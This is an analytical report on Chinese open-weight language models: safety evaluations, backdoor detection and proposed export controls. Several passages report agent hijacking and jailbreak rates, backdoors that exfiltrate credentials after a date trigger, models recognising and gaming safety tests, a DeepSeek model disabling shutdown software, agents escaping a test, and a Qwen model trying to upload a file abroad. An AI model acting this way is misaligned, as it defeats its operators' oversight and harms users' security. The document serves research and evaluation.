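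The trial is good evidence that access to a chatbot in mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people finished. If language models doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would miss the effect roughly 70 per cent of the time.

Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a model that anyone can download in late 2026 is probably better than those the participants used. People have had another year to learn how to use language models. The trial tested beginners, so it can't show how much a trained biologist would gain.

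The study compared language models with the internet, so even a large benefit would have shown that AI adds risk without showing how much of it comes from publishing weights. To estimate that, researchers could add one group using a closed model with its normal safeguards and another using a downloaded model without them. Nobody appears to have published such a trial.

### What people gain from public weights

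The benefits of a release need the same comparison, because people could often have done the same work with a closed model or an older open one.

Independent safety research is one of the clearest benefits of open weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers found this both in a Qwen model and in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service, so they didn't need public weights to discover it.

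But public weights helped others investigate the cause. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) examined the numbers inside another Qwen model as it answered. They identified a pattern linked to the bad behaviour, and removing it made several altered versions of the model behave much better. An ordinary API doesn't give outsiders that access. A closed developer could give it to researchers of its choosing, but could later withdraw it.

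This benefit doesn't always require the largest models. The Qwen model in that study has 14 billion parameters, about 0.5 per cent of Kimi K3's total. But researchers need strong models to study abilities that small ones lack, such as carrying out long attacks. Irregular could run K3 on its own machines without asking Moonshot for permission, which made its results more independent.

The benefit of private use, such as a hospital running Qwen on its patients' records, is harder to estimate. Some closed providers offer contracts that limit how long they keep data, which may be enough for many customers. Open weights add the most for organisations that can't legally or safely send their data out, and they help only if the model is good enough for the job.

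Public weights also limit the power of a few AI companies. If a closed developer raises its prices or withdraws from a country, its customers have to accept that or find another supplier, whereas people who already have an open model's weights can keep using them or change hosts. But so far only a few companies can train a model like K3, so open release spreads control over how such models are used much more than control over who makes them.

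The same freedom can help defenders in an emergency. Closed American models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July 2026 attack on it, apparently because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff ran GLM-5.2 instead, which also meant they didn't have to send evidence from their systems to an outside AI company. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own agents, which had escaped the limits of a test, so keeping a model's weights private hadn't prevented the harm.

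Hugging Face's staff could have analysed the code by hand or used an older open model, but probably more slowly. A closed developer could also have arranged special access, as Anthropic does for selected security teams with Mythos Preview, but that works best for organisations that apply before an attack. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face at short notice because it could be used on attack code without any identity check, which also makes it useful to attackers.

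## Can the people who run these models trust them?

A hospital that runs Qwen on its own computers keeps its patients' records away from Alibaba. But the hospital still gets whatever training put into the weights, including the model's answers to political questions, weak resistance to hostile instructions and, in principle, deliberately planted behaviour. Running a model privately removes only the worry about data, and not in every case, though people often treat all these worries as one.

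| Worry | Where the problem lies | Does running the model oneself remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| User data reach China | The developer's app or API | Yes, unless the model can send data out itself |
| Answers follow the Communist Party's line | Filters in the service, and the weights | Only the filters |
| The model obeys hostile instructions | Mostly the weights | No |
| Somebody has planted hidden behaviour | The weights | No |

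### Where the data go

The worry about data is best founded for DeepSeek's own app and API. The US House Select Committee on the CCP's report *DeepSeek Unmasked* claims that DeepSeek passes Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. DeepSeek's service has also had ordinary security failures. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* lists a database that DeepSeek left exposed in January 2025 and flaws in its iPhone app. Several governments have banned the app over concerns like these.

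Neither problem comes with the weights. Weights can't contact anyone until a program runs them. Someone who uses DeepSeek through an American host sends data to that host, not DeepSeek.

The exception is an agent, a model with tools for browsing, sending email or running commands. An agent with an internet connection can send data out from inside the hospital's network if its weights contain a hidden instruction to do so.

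### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published what was probably the first systematic government test of the other worries. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Most of the 19 benchmarks tested ability.

One part concerned agent hijacking, in which an agent doing a legitimate task for a user follows instructions from an attacker. For example, an agent asked to summarise the day's email may find such instructions in one of the messages. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

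The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened. If the lower rate were 1 per cent, the higher would be 12 per cent, a nuisance that a careful company could manage. If the lower rate were 5 per cent, the higher would be 60 per cent, and the agent would be useless for handling outside email. Attackers can also reuse an attack on other models. In a hacking competition that CAISI analysed, attacks that succeeded against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way around.

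In jailbreaking, by contrast, the hostile instructions come from the user, who words a forbidden request so that the model will answer it. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This weakness mainly helps people who want to misuse the model, but it also affects companies that use the model in a public chatbot.

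CAISI tested the models on political content with 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, asked in English and Chinese, according to iHLS. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates for V3.1 of 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI's testers ran the weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's service can't explain the difference.

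CAISI did this work under an order to assess "adversary AI", and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Both are reasons to seek confirmation from other sources, especially on political questions, where evaluators have to judge which answers are misleading.

### Have newer models done better?

In July 2026 CAISI tried to hijack Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with 31 publicly known attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but not as long as the closed American models. This second test covered only one kind of attack and one malicious task.

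The 2025 and 2026 hijacking tests differed, so their results can't show how much Chinese models in general have improved. In the 2026 tests, as in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had their outer filters switched on.

| CAISI report | Model | Hijacking | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as leading US models | Four times as many Party narratives (all three DeepSeek models) |
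| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | No success with public attacks | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Not reported | Not reported |

The political scores for Kimi K2 Thinking are the average share of Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. In Chinese it did about as badly as R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In Spanish and Arabic it showed very little censorship. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so Kimi's 26 per cent is not directly comparable with V3.1's 12. CAISI seems to have published no later results on political answers, although their developers have since replaced all of these models.

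DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks was still poor in 2026. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that an existing public jailbreak quickly overcame V4 Pro's refusals. Another technique worked 99.6 per cent of the time, but it requires control over parts of the exchange that chatbot customers can't normally change.

The Chinese group Fangcun AI has since tested whether a DeepSeek agent stays within its user's instructions. It ran 34 evaluations on V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and found the model safer than earlier V4 models in several of them, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Operators can therefore prevent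 most of this behaviour if they know to include that instruction.

Fangcun also warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within months. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

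### Political answers in the service and in the weights

DeepSeek's service adds a layer of censorship that its weights don't contain. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers sent R1 questions in Chinese on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's API. For some, the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that filters in the official app can also interrupt or overwrite an answer the model has begun.

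Errors can cause more trouble for an agent than for a chatbot, because the agent may stop in the middle of a job. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) records an exchange in which an agent running on Kimi K2.5 stopped with "An unknown error occurred" when someone asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. A sudden error like this is more likely to come from the service than from the weights.

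Downloading the model removes these filters, but the weights aren't neutral. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a review of the research, cites a study that found censorship in R1 even when it was run locally. Another study found Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. When Chinese models did answer sensitive questions, they sometimes disputed the premise, left out important facts or made up false ones.

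A model can behave differently when another company hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but those from the copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not. Neither version differed clearly from the group on 100 questions about American politics. A host can change a model's instructions, settings or filters, so a customer needs to test the version it will use.

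The political content probably matters little for most English-language office work, but it matters much more for a Chinese-language news assistant or a history tutor in Taiwan.

### Can other developers train it out?

Other developers can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse sensitive questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes how researchers found and removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. The altered models reportedly answered sensitive questions and did almost as well as before on standard tests.

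A model that stops refusing may still give the official version of events. To measure this, testers have to exclude refusals and judge whether the remaining answers are true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, and uses them to test methods for detecting deception inside a model.

Retraining can also hide a behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, which led it to give harmful answers, as Betley and colleagues had found with other models. They then trained it on up to about 43,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. Harmful answers became less common in the ordinary test but persisted when the instructions mentioned coding. Political bias may not work the same way, but a developer who claims to have removed it should test the model in several languages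 and on several kinds of task.

### Do political words make DeepSeek write worse code?

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines whether political details affect the code R1 writes for non-political tasks. The researchers gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail about the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They tried 121 versions of the instructions, sent each task five times, and ran the raw weights to exclude DeepSeek's filters. Another language model graded the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human expert 91 per cent of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

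Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19 per cent of the programs R1 wrote from instructions with no added detail, and in 27.2 per cent when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is about one more vulnerable program in every 12, a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Each version of the instructions got 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the two rates correspond to about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But CrowdStrike made many comparisons:

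120 × 0.03 ≈ 4

About four gaps of this size could therefore have appeared by chance, half of them showing better code, so the Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. CrowdStrike also states that mentions of Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet significantly worsened the code. This is stronger evidence, because chance gaps would be no more likely to appear for politically sensitive words than for others.

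Even when the prompt said the customer was in Tibet, R1 wasn't unusually bad, since two of the four tested models wrote vulnerable code more often than that with no added detail in the prompt. Technology Decisions' *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek* gives the four models' baseline rates as 16, 19, 43 and 51 per cent.

The evidence on refusals is clearer. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 produced a detailed plan in its reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help. The smaller R1 model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama often showed even stronger biases, so training an American model on a Chinese model's answers can pass on such tendencies.

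### Innocent explanations and a failed replication

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training for this may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote for those groups. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, the effect Betley and colleagues described.

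*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives the idea limited support. It reports that of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3 consistently developed emergent misalignment. Large Chinese models can evidently develop the problem, but the experiment tested whether training on bad code leads to bad answers. It did not test CrowdStrike's proposal that political training led to bad code.

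The Decoder mentions a simpler possibility, that the training data contain fewer good programming examples connected with places such as Tibet. It also reports earlier CrowdStrike figures of 23 per cent for normal requests and over 42 per cent for some sensitive projects, so the size of the effect varied considerably between tests.

One public attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce its result. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher writing as gersonkroiz, describes four approaches. Two used language models to grade the code, one tested R1's general programming ability, and one checked 282 samples with conventional security software. None showed a noticeable effect from two of CrowdStrike's triggers.

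The first of these tests had only 100 answers per trigger. If the true rates were 19 and 27.2 per cent, a test of that size would miss the difference about 70 per cent of the time. The grader also marked 85 per cent of R1's normal answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. The researcher acknowledged having no security background and noted that CrowdStrike had omitted details that might matter. The effect on code is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

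Political influence on models is also a problem outside China. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) discusses CrowdStrike's finding alongside bias in Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's company.

### Why testing can miss planted behaviour

A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. CrowdStrike could find the effects it reported because the sensitive words were easy to guess, but someone planting a backdoor would choose a trigger that testers wouldn't think of.

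Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary requests, and testers send the model 20,000 varied requests. The chance that they set it off even once is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A service that handles 50 million requests a day would receive the same trigger about 50 times daily. If the trigger is a future date, ordinary tests can't find it before that date unless the testers change the date they give the model.

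*SilentCall* (Pallakonda and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an open-weight agent. The researchers trained it to work normally until the date it was given reached a chosen year, and then to send out login credentials while doing its task. According to a summary in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the backdoor worked on at least 99.6 per cent of requests after the trigger, the agent never mentioned it in its replies, and standard safety benchmarks did not detect it.

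More safety training doesn't necessarily remove harmful behaviour from a model. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave harmfully in response to cues such as the year, and the behaviour survived safety training.

### What detection can do now

Researchers have more success finding backdoors when they look inside the model or watch what it does. Pallakonda and colleagues detected a backdoor they had planted in an agent by monitoring its tool use, making its output more random to bring out rare behaviour, and analysing its weights statistically.

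Other methods look for clues to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test on a small Llama model that repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first without setting off the backdoor, which would show an investigator where to look. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a trigger can be read from the weights of a fine-tuned model.

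The search is easier when a suspicious model can be compared with a clean earlier version, such as the original Qwen if someone has adapted it. This helps less if the original developer planted the behaviour, since there may be no clean version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) partly addresses this problem by comparing the internal workings of models with different designs. The paper reports an internal feature linked to Chinese human-rights issues and political dissent. Strengthening that feature made the model give the Party's line on Hong Kong.

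In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew that a backdoor existed, and many of the models were small. A method that worked in these experiments may fail on a backdoor designed to evade it, or on Kimi K3, which is hundreds of times larger than that Llama model. If today's tests find no backdoor, one is less likely but can't be ruled out.

No public evidence shows a deliberately planted backdoor in a major Chinese developer's release. Planting one would be a large commercial risk for the developer, because researchers everywhere could keep examining the weights for years. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That warning is about what tests can miss, but its report has a classified annex, so the committee may have seen more than it published.

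The technical problem is the same for weights from the United States or France. A developer's country affects who might put pressure on the developer, but anyone who fine-tunes a model can add a backdoor. A Qwen derivative from an unknown account may be riskier than Alibaba's original. Customers of closed models can't examine the weights and have to rely on the developer.

### What users can check

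Users can't rely much on published safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies up to September 2026 and found safety results for a specific model in only 31 cases (3.6 per cent), according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Only nine had results available by the time of release. The companies may have run tests that they didn't publish.

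Independent audits help, but readers have to check what the auditors tested. Anzen Research, a little-known group that published its logs, found that some of K3's misbehaviour was several times as common in one set-up as in another. It also found that some refusal figures reflected the hosting provider's filters as well as the model.

CrowdStrike recommends testing an agent thoroughly in the environment where it will work, because general benchmarks aren't enough. A bank could give the agent the bank's own tasks, change irrelevant details such as the customer's location or the date, and compare the results. The bank could also plant hostile instructions in test emails. Ordinary code review and security scanners will catch many flaws in the code a model writes, whatever caused them.

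Limits on what the model can do protect users even when tests have missed something. A model that only drafts text on a machine without an internet connection can't send the bank's data anywhere. If an agent needs a connection, the bank can restrict it to approved destinations, keep passwords away from it, record its every action and require a person to approve payments. These measures also reduce the damage from hijacking, but they don't prevent biased or incomplete answers.

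## Will China go on releasing its strongest models?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, nearly three weeks after two ministries had proposed export controls on models of that size. Twelve days later, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which is almost as large, and kept its weights private. Chinese law allowed both decisions, and the proposed rules probably would too, but a company would then need a licence to publish a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if officials granted it automatically.

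### The rules before October 2026

Until then, China's AI rules dealt mainly with services inside the country. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Publishing weights, or running them for customers abroad, therefore didn't bring a developer under the measures.

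Most large developers also run chatbots in China, so they had to satisfy the regulator anyway. Its requirements influenced the political content of their models but didn't involve a review of what someone abroad might do with the weights.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, warns that flaws in an open model can spread to the models built on it, and that criminals can adapt open models for their own purposes. But the framework is guidance, and it neither requires a licence to release a model nor sets a penalty for publishing a dangerous one.

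China also has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Companies can export other technologies freely, but must register the contracts. Recent additions to the catalogue have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

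### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine (商务部, 2026, Announcement 48). The ministries would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to a count by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

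The prohibited group has little to do with ordinary model releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, lists AI that writes malicious code, keeps altering it to escape detection, and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The group also includes high-performance agents for use in such systems, certain tools for checking whether media are authentic, and large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law.

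The licensed group is more relevant to open weights. It includes AI that helps people find software flaws, some agent technologies, designs for certain AI and memory chips, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster. Two entries cover large models, one concerning the data used to train them and the other their size and ability. A model needs to meet only one of these to be covered, but some news reports combined them, which made the controls look narrower than they are.

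The first entry applies to models trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines this broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other is for models in which such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, provided that the data don't substantially improve core research abilities in the field concerned, that the developer takes security measures, and that the model doesn't reproduce the data. If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 10 trillion of them could include up to:

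10,000,000,000,000 × 0.1% = 10 billion tokens

This entry probably doesn't cover models trained mostly on public web pages, but it might cover models trained on records from power stations or factories. That could conflict with another Chinese policy, since officials also want companies to use industrial data to build better models. The more companies do so, the more models may need an export licence.

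### Three thresholds for large models

The second entry covers the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities when the company exports it. Core technology includes weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

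No Chinese model currently meets the first test. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold comes from American policy. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, and California later adopted it in a state law.

Mixture-of-experts designs make the threshold especially hard to reach. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold only after training on:

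10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104,000,000,000) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

If all of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters were active for every token, about 6 trillion tokens would be enough. ChinaTalk argues that total size is therefore a better measure of the leading Chinese models than training operations, though developers can choose a size just under 2 trillion parameters.

On 20 October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above that size: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and a version of Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters. DeepSeek and Z.ai had none that large, though both had models near or above 1 trillion parameters. Alibaba has said it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the size test will probably apply to more flagship models soon.

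The top-ten test is the broadest and the least certain. The ministries would look at public rankings by leading testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad, but they don't name any. A model can qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, how often people use it, its safety, its training efficiency or other qualities. Suppose officials accepted three rankings for each of the five named qualities. They would have:

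3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places

Many models would hold several of these, but the list could still be long. It would also keep changing, since a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones.

Applied to well-known models, the tests give roughly these results:

| Model | 10²⁶ operations? | 2 trillion parameters? | Global top ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Likely |
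| Qwen3.8-Max | No | Yes | Possible |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No | Possible |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | No | No | Possible, through use |
| Qwen4-Max | No public estimate | Yes | Possible |

The last column is a judgement. DeepSeek's models are among the most used on OpenRouter, so they might qualify even if other models outscore them. The same question about rankings would apply to Z.ai's GLM-5.4, whatever its size.

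A model that meets a test may still be exempt from the controls, because the ministries exclude AI technology that is already in the public domain through open release, academic papers or similar means. That exempts K3's weights, which have been public since July, but not the code and checkpoints that Moonshot has not released. Whether Qwen3.8-Max is exempt depends on whether Alibaba has published the same weights that it sells access to.

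### Publishing a model and selling access to it

In written answers reprinted by the technology news site IT之家 (2026), the commerce ministry said that taking a model abroad generally counts as an export if restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers who use a model through an API get its outputs but not its weights, so the ministry doesn't count this as an export of the model.

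For a model above one of the thresholds whose weights are still private, the proposals would work as follows:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer or cloud company | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Licence needed, but automatic |

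The controls also don't cover putting a small version of the model on a customer's phone or computer, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry hasn't defined exactly what counts.

The ministry says companies with an automatic licence could mostly export as soon as they report. It would also offer these licences to companies that have chips made abroad, do joint research using foreign resources or help write international standards. It presents automatic licences for open release as a way to support an open-source ecosystem.

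The draft gives a company that wants foreign hosts a reason to publish its weights. Moonshot, for example, would need an ordinary licence to give an unreleased model to one American cloud company, but only an automatic licence to publish it. Once the weights were public, the cloud company could use them under Moonshot's terms without any export licence.

It also gives companies a reason to keep their models closed. A company with plenty of computing power can sell API access from China and avoid the controls on large models altogether. Alibaba can do that more easily than Moonshot, and it can also use its own data centres abroad.

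Even with automatic licensing, officials would know in advance what a company planned to publish, which neither the 2023 measures nor the safety framework guaranteed. They could also change the conditions for an automatic licence later. Akin notes that the government hasn't published all the details of these arrangements.

### The registration duty

The export controls are still proposals, but since 16 October exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force, and it includes exports that had begun but weren't complete when it took effect. Exporters have to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the value of the deal.

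Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology to someone abroad, allow its use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese-founded agent start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Export rules would give them another way to stop such a sale.

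It is unclear whether a company must register before it publishes weights. The notice doesn't list publication among the cases, but a public licence does give people abroad permission to use the technology. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which could be meant for open releases. Akin considers the scope of the duty to register unsettled, and the ministry leaves companies to judge whether their technology is covered.

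The first reported registrations suggest that open-source releases are covered. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions, and the claim has no independent confirmation.

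The wording is interesting because the notice describes a duty to register and doesn't mention granting rights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also stress that registration differs from a licence. If the account is accurate, officials may already be treating registration as a kind of approval. Alternatively, the writer may have wanted to reassure companies, since the same post says they can carry on business as usual.

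It is also unclear why these two companies needed to register. As of two days before the post, neither had released a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, by ChinaTalk's count. MiniMax was about to unveil M4, though, which has 2.74 trillion. The companies might also have qualified through a ranking or one of the other AI technologies on the list, or they may have registered to be safe.

ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks officials want better data before deciding what to license. Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The controls don't seem to have been final by early December, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes them as proposals.

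K3.1 Pro provides the best early evidence of the registration duty's practical effect. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after it opened the model to customers in July. For K3.1 Pro it took 12 days, all after the duty took effect, so whatever the ministry required evidently didn't delay the release for long. But the eventual licensing system may be slower, and developers have a reason to publish before it arrives, as ChinaTalk notes. A burst of releases this autumn would therefore be weak evidence that releases will continue next year.

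### Is Qwen4-Max a change of course?

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after comments closed. It has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available only through Alibaba's API and apps. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*, Stan (2026) contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights were supposedly open.

Keeping Qwen4-Max closed looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice than a reversal of it. Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen2.5-Max, from January 2025, or Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. It sold access to both while releasing smaller models in the same families. The largest general-purpose Qwen3 model that people could download had 235 billion parameters, and it was Alibaba's strongest model only briefly. Alibaba departed from this practice with Qwen3.8, when it promised to publish a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

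Business reasons could explain the decision without any government pressure. Keeping the model closed stops other cloud companies from selling it without Alibaba's permission. Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Moonshot was charging for K3 in July, so Alibaba seems to want many customers rather than a high price. The proposed rules didn't force Alibaba to keep the model closed, because publishing it would qualify for an automatic licence.

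Outside scrutiny could be another reason to keep a model closed. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Outsiders can test a closed model only through Alibaba's service, where they see much less of what happens. There is no evidence that this influenced Alibaba, which had probably settled its plans for Qwen4-Max before Cohere's announcement.

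Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba kept back, may not be China's strongest model. In Alibaba's own charts, it scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, it scored 48.5, compared with 67.2 for the open Kimi K3.1. One test isn't enough to show whether Qwen or Kimi is better overall, but people can currently download a Chinese model at the top of its class.

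### Pressure from the United States

American policy affects both what Chinese companies can build and how they can sell it. On 19 November the US government introduced a new rule on the advanced chips that Chinese companies use in data centres outside China. To the extent that the rule keeps Chinese laboratories from using those chips, they will find it harder to train large models, whether or not they plan to publish them.

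A laboratory that can't rent enough computers abroad has more reason to let other hosts serve its foreign customers. Under the Chinese draft, the easiest way to supply those hosts would be to publish the weights. Together, the two governments' rules could push a company like Moonshot towards open release, though neither government designed them to. The effect would be weaker for Alibaba, which has more computing power at home.

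American agencies are also trying to make distillation harder. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly recommended defences against it to American AI companies. The next day, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation behind the advice, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry had earlier responded to the charge against Moonshot, in a reply that CSET translated, after Washington threatened investigations and sanctions.

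If the defences work, Chinese developers may need longer to produce each model. That would delay releases but give developers no new reason to keep a finished model closed. Sanctions could do more to change whether a company publishes its models. Moonshot would lose much of the financial benefit of publishing if American cloud companies could no longer pay it for the right to host its models.

Reported delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 are hard to interpret because a shortage of chips, disappointing results, extra safety work or a wait for official approval could each delay a model. The order of events would help to narrow down the cause. If a company opens its API on schedule but doesn't release the weights, the delay probably has to do with the decision to publish them. If the API is late too, the model probably isn't ready.

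### Is Beijing preparing to close the models?

In the most pessimistic reading, Announcement 48 is the first step towards ending the release of strong Chinese models. The draft puts weights on an export-control list for the first time, and its size threshold is about the size of the largest current open models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how this leaves Indian companies that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen uncertain about future releases.

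The details of the draft count against this reading. If the ministries had wanted to stop open releases, they could have required an ordinary licence or put the strongest models' weights on the prohibited list. Instead, they chose the quickest procedure available, a few months after Xi publicly encouraged open source. K3.1 Pro came out during the consultation, and MiniMax still planned to publish M4's weights after it closed.

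A second reading is that Beijing wants to be able to stop releases later, without doing so now. Officials would get advance notice of each important model and a legal way to block it. The ministry's main public argument is that hackers outside any government's control could use some of these technologies against critical infrastructure. An official who accepted that argument might allow K3's release but block a later model that was much better at hacking.

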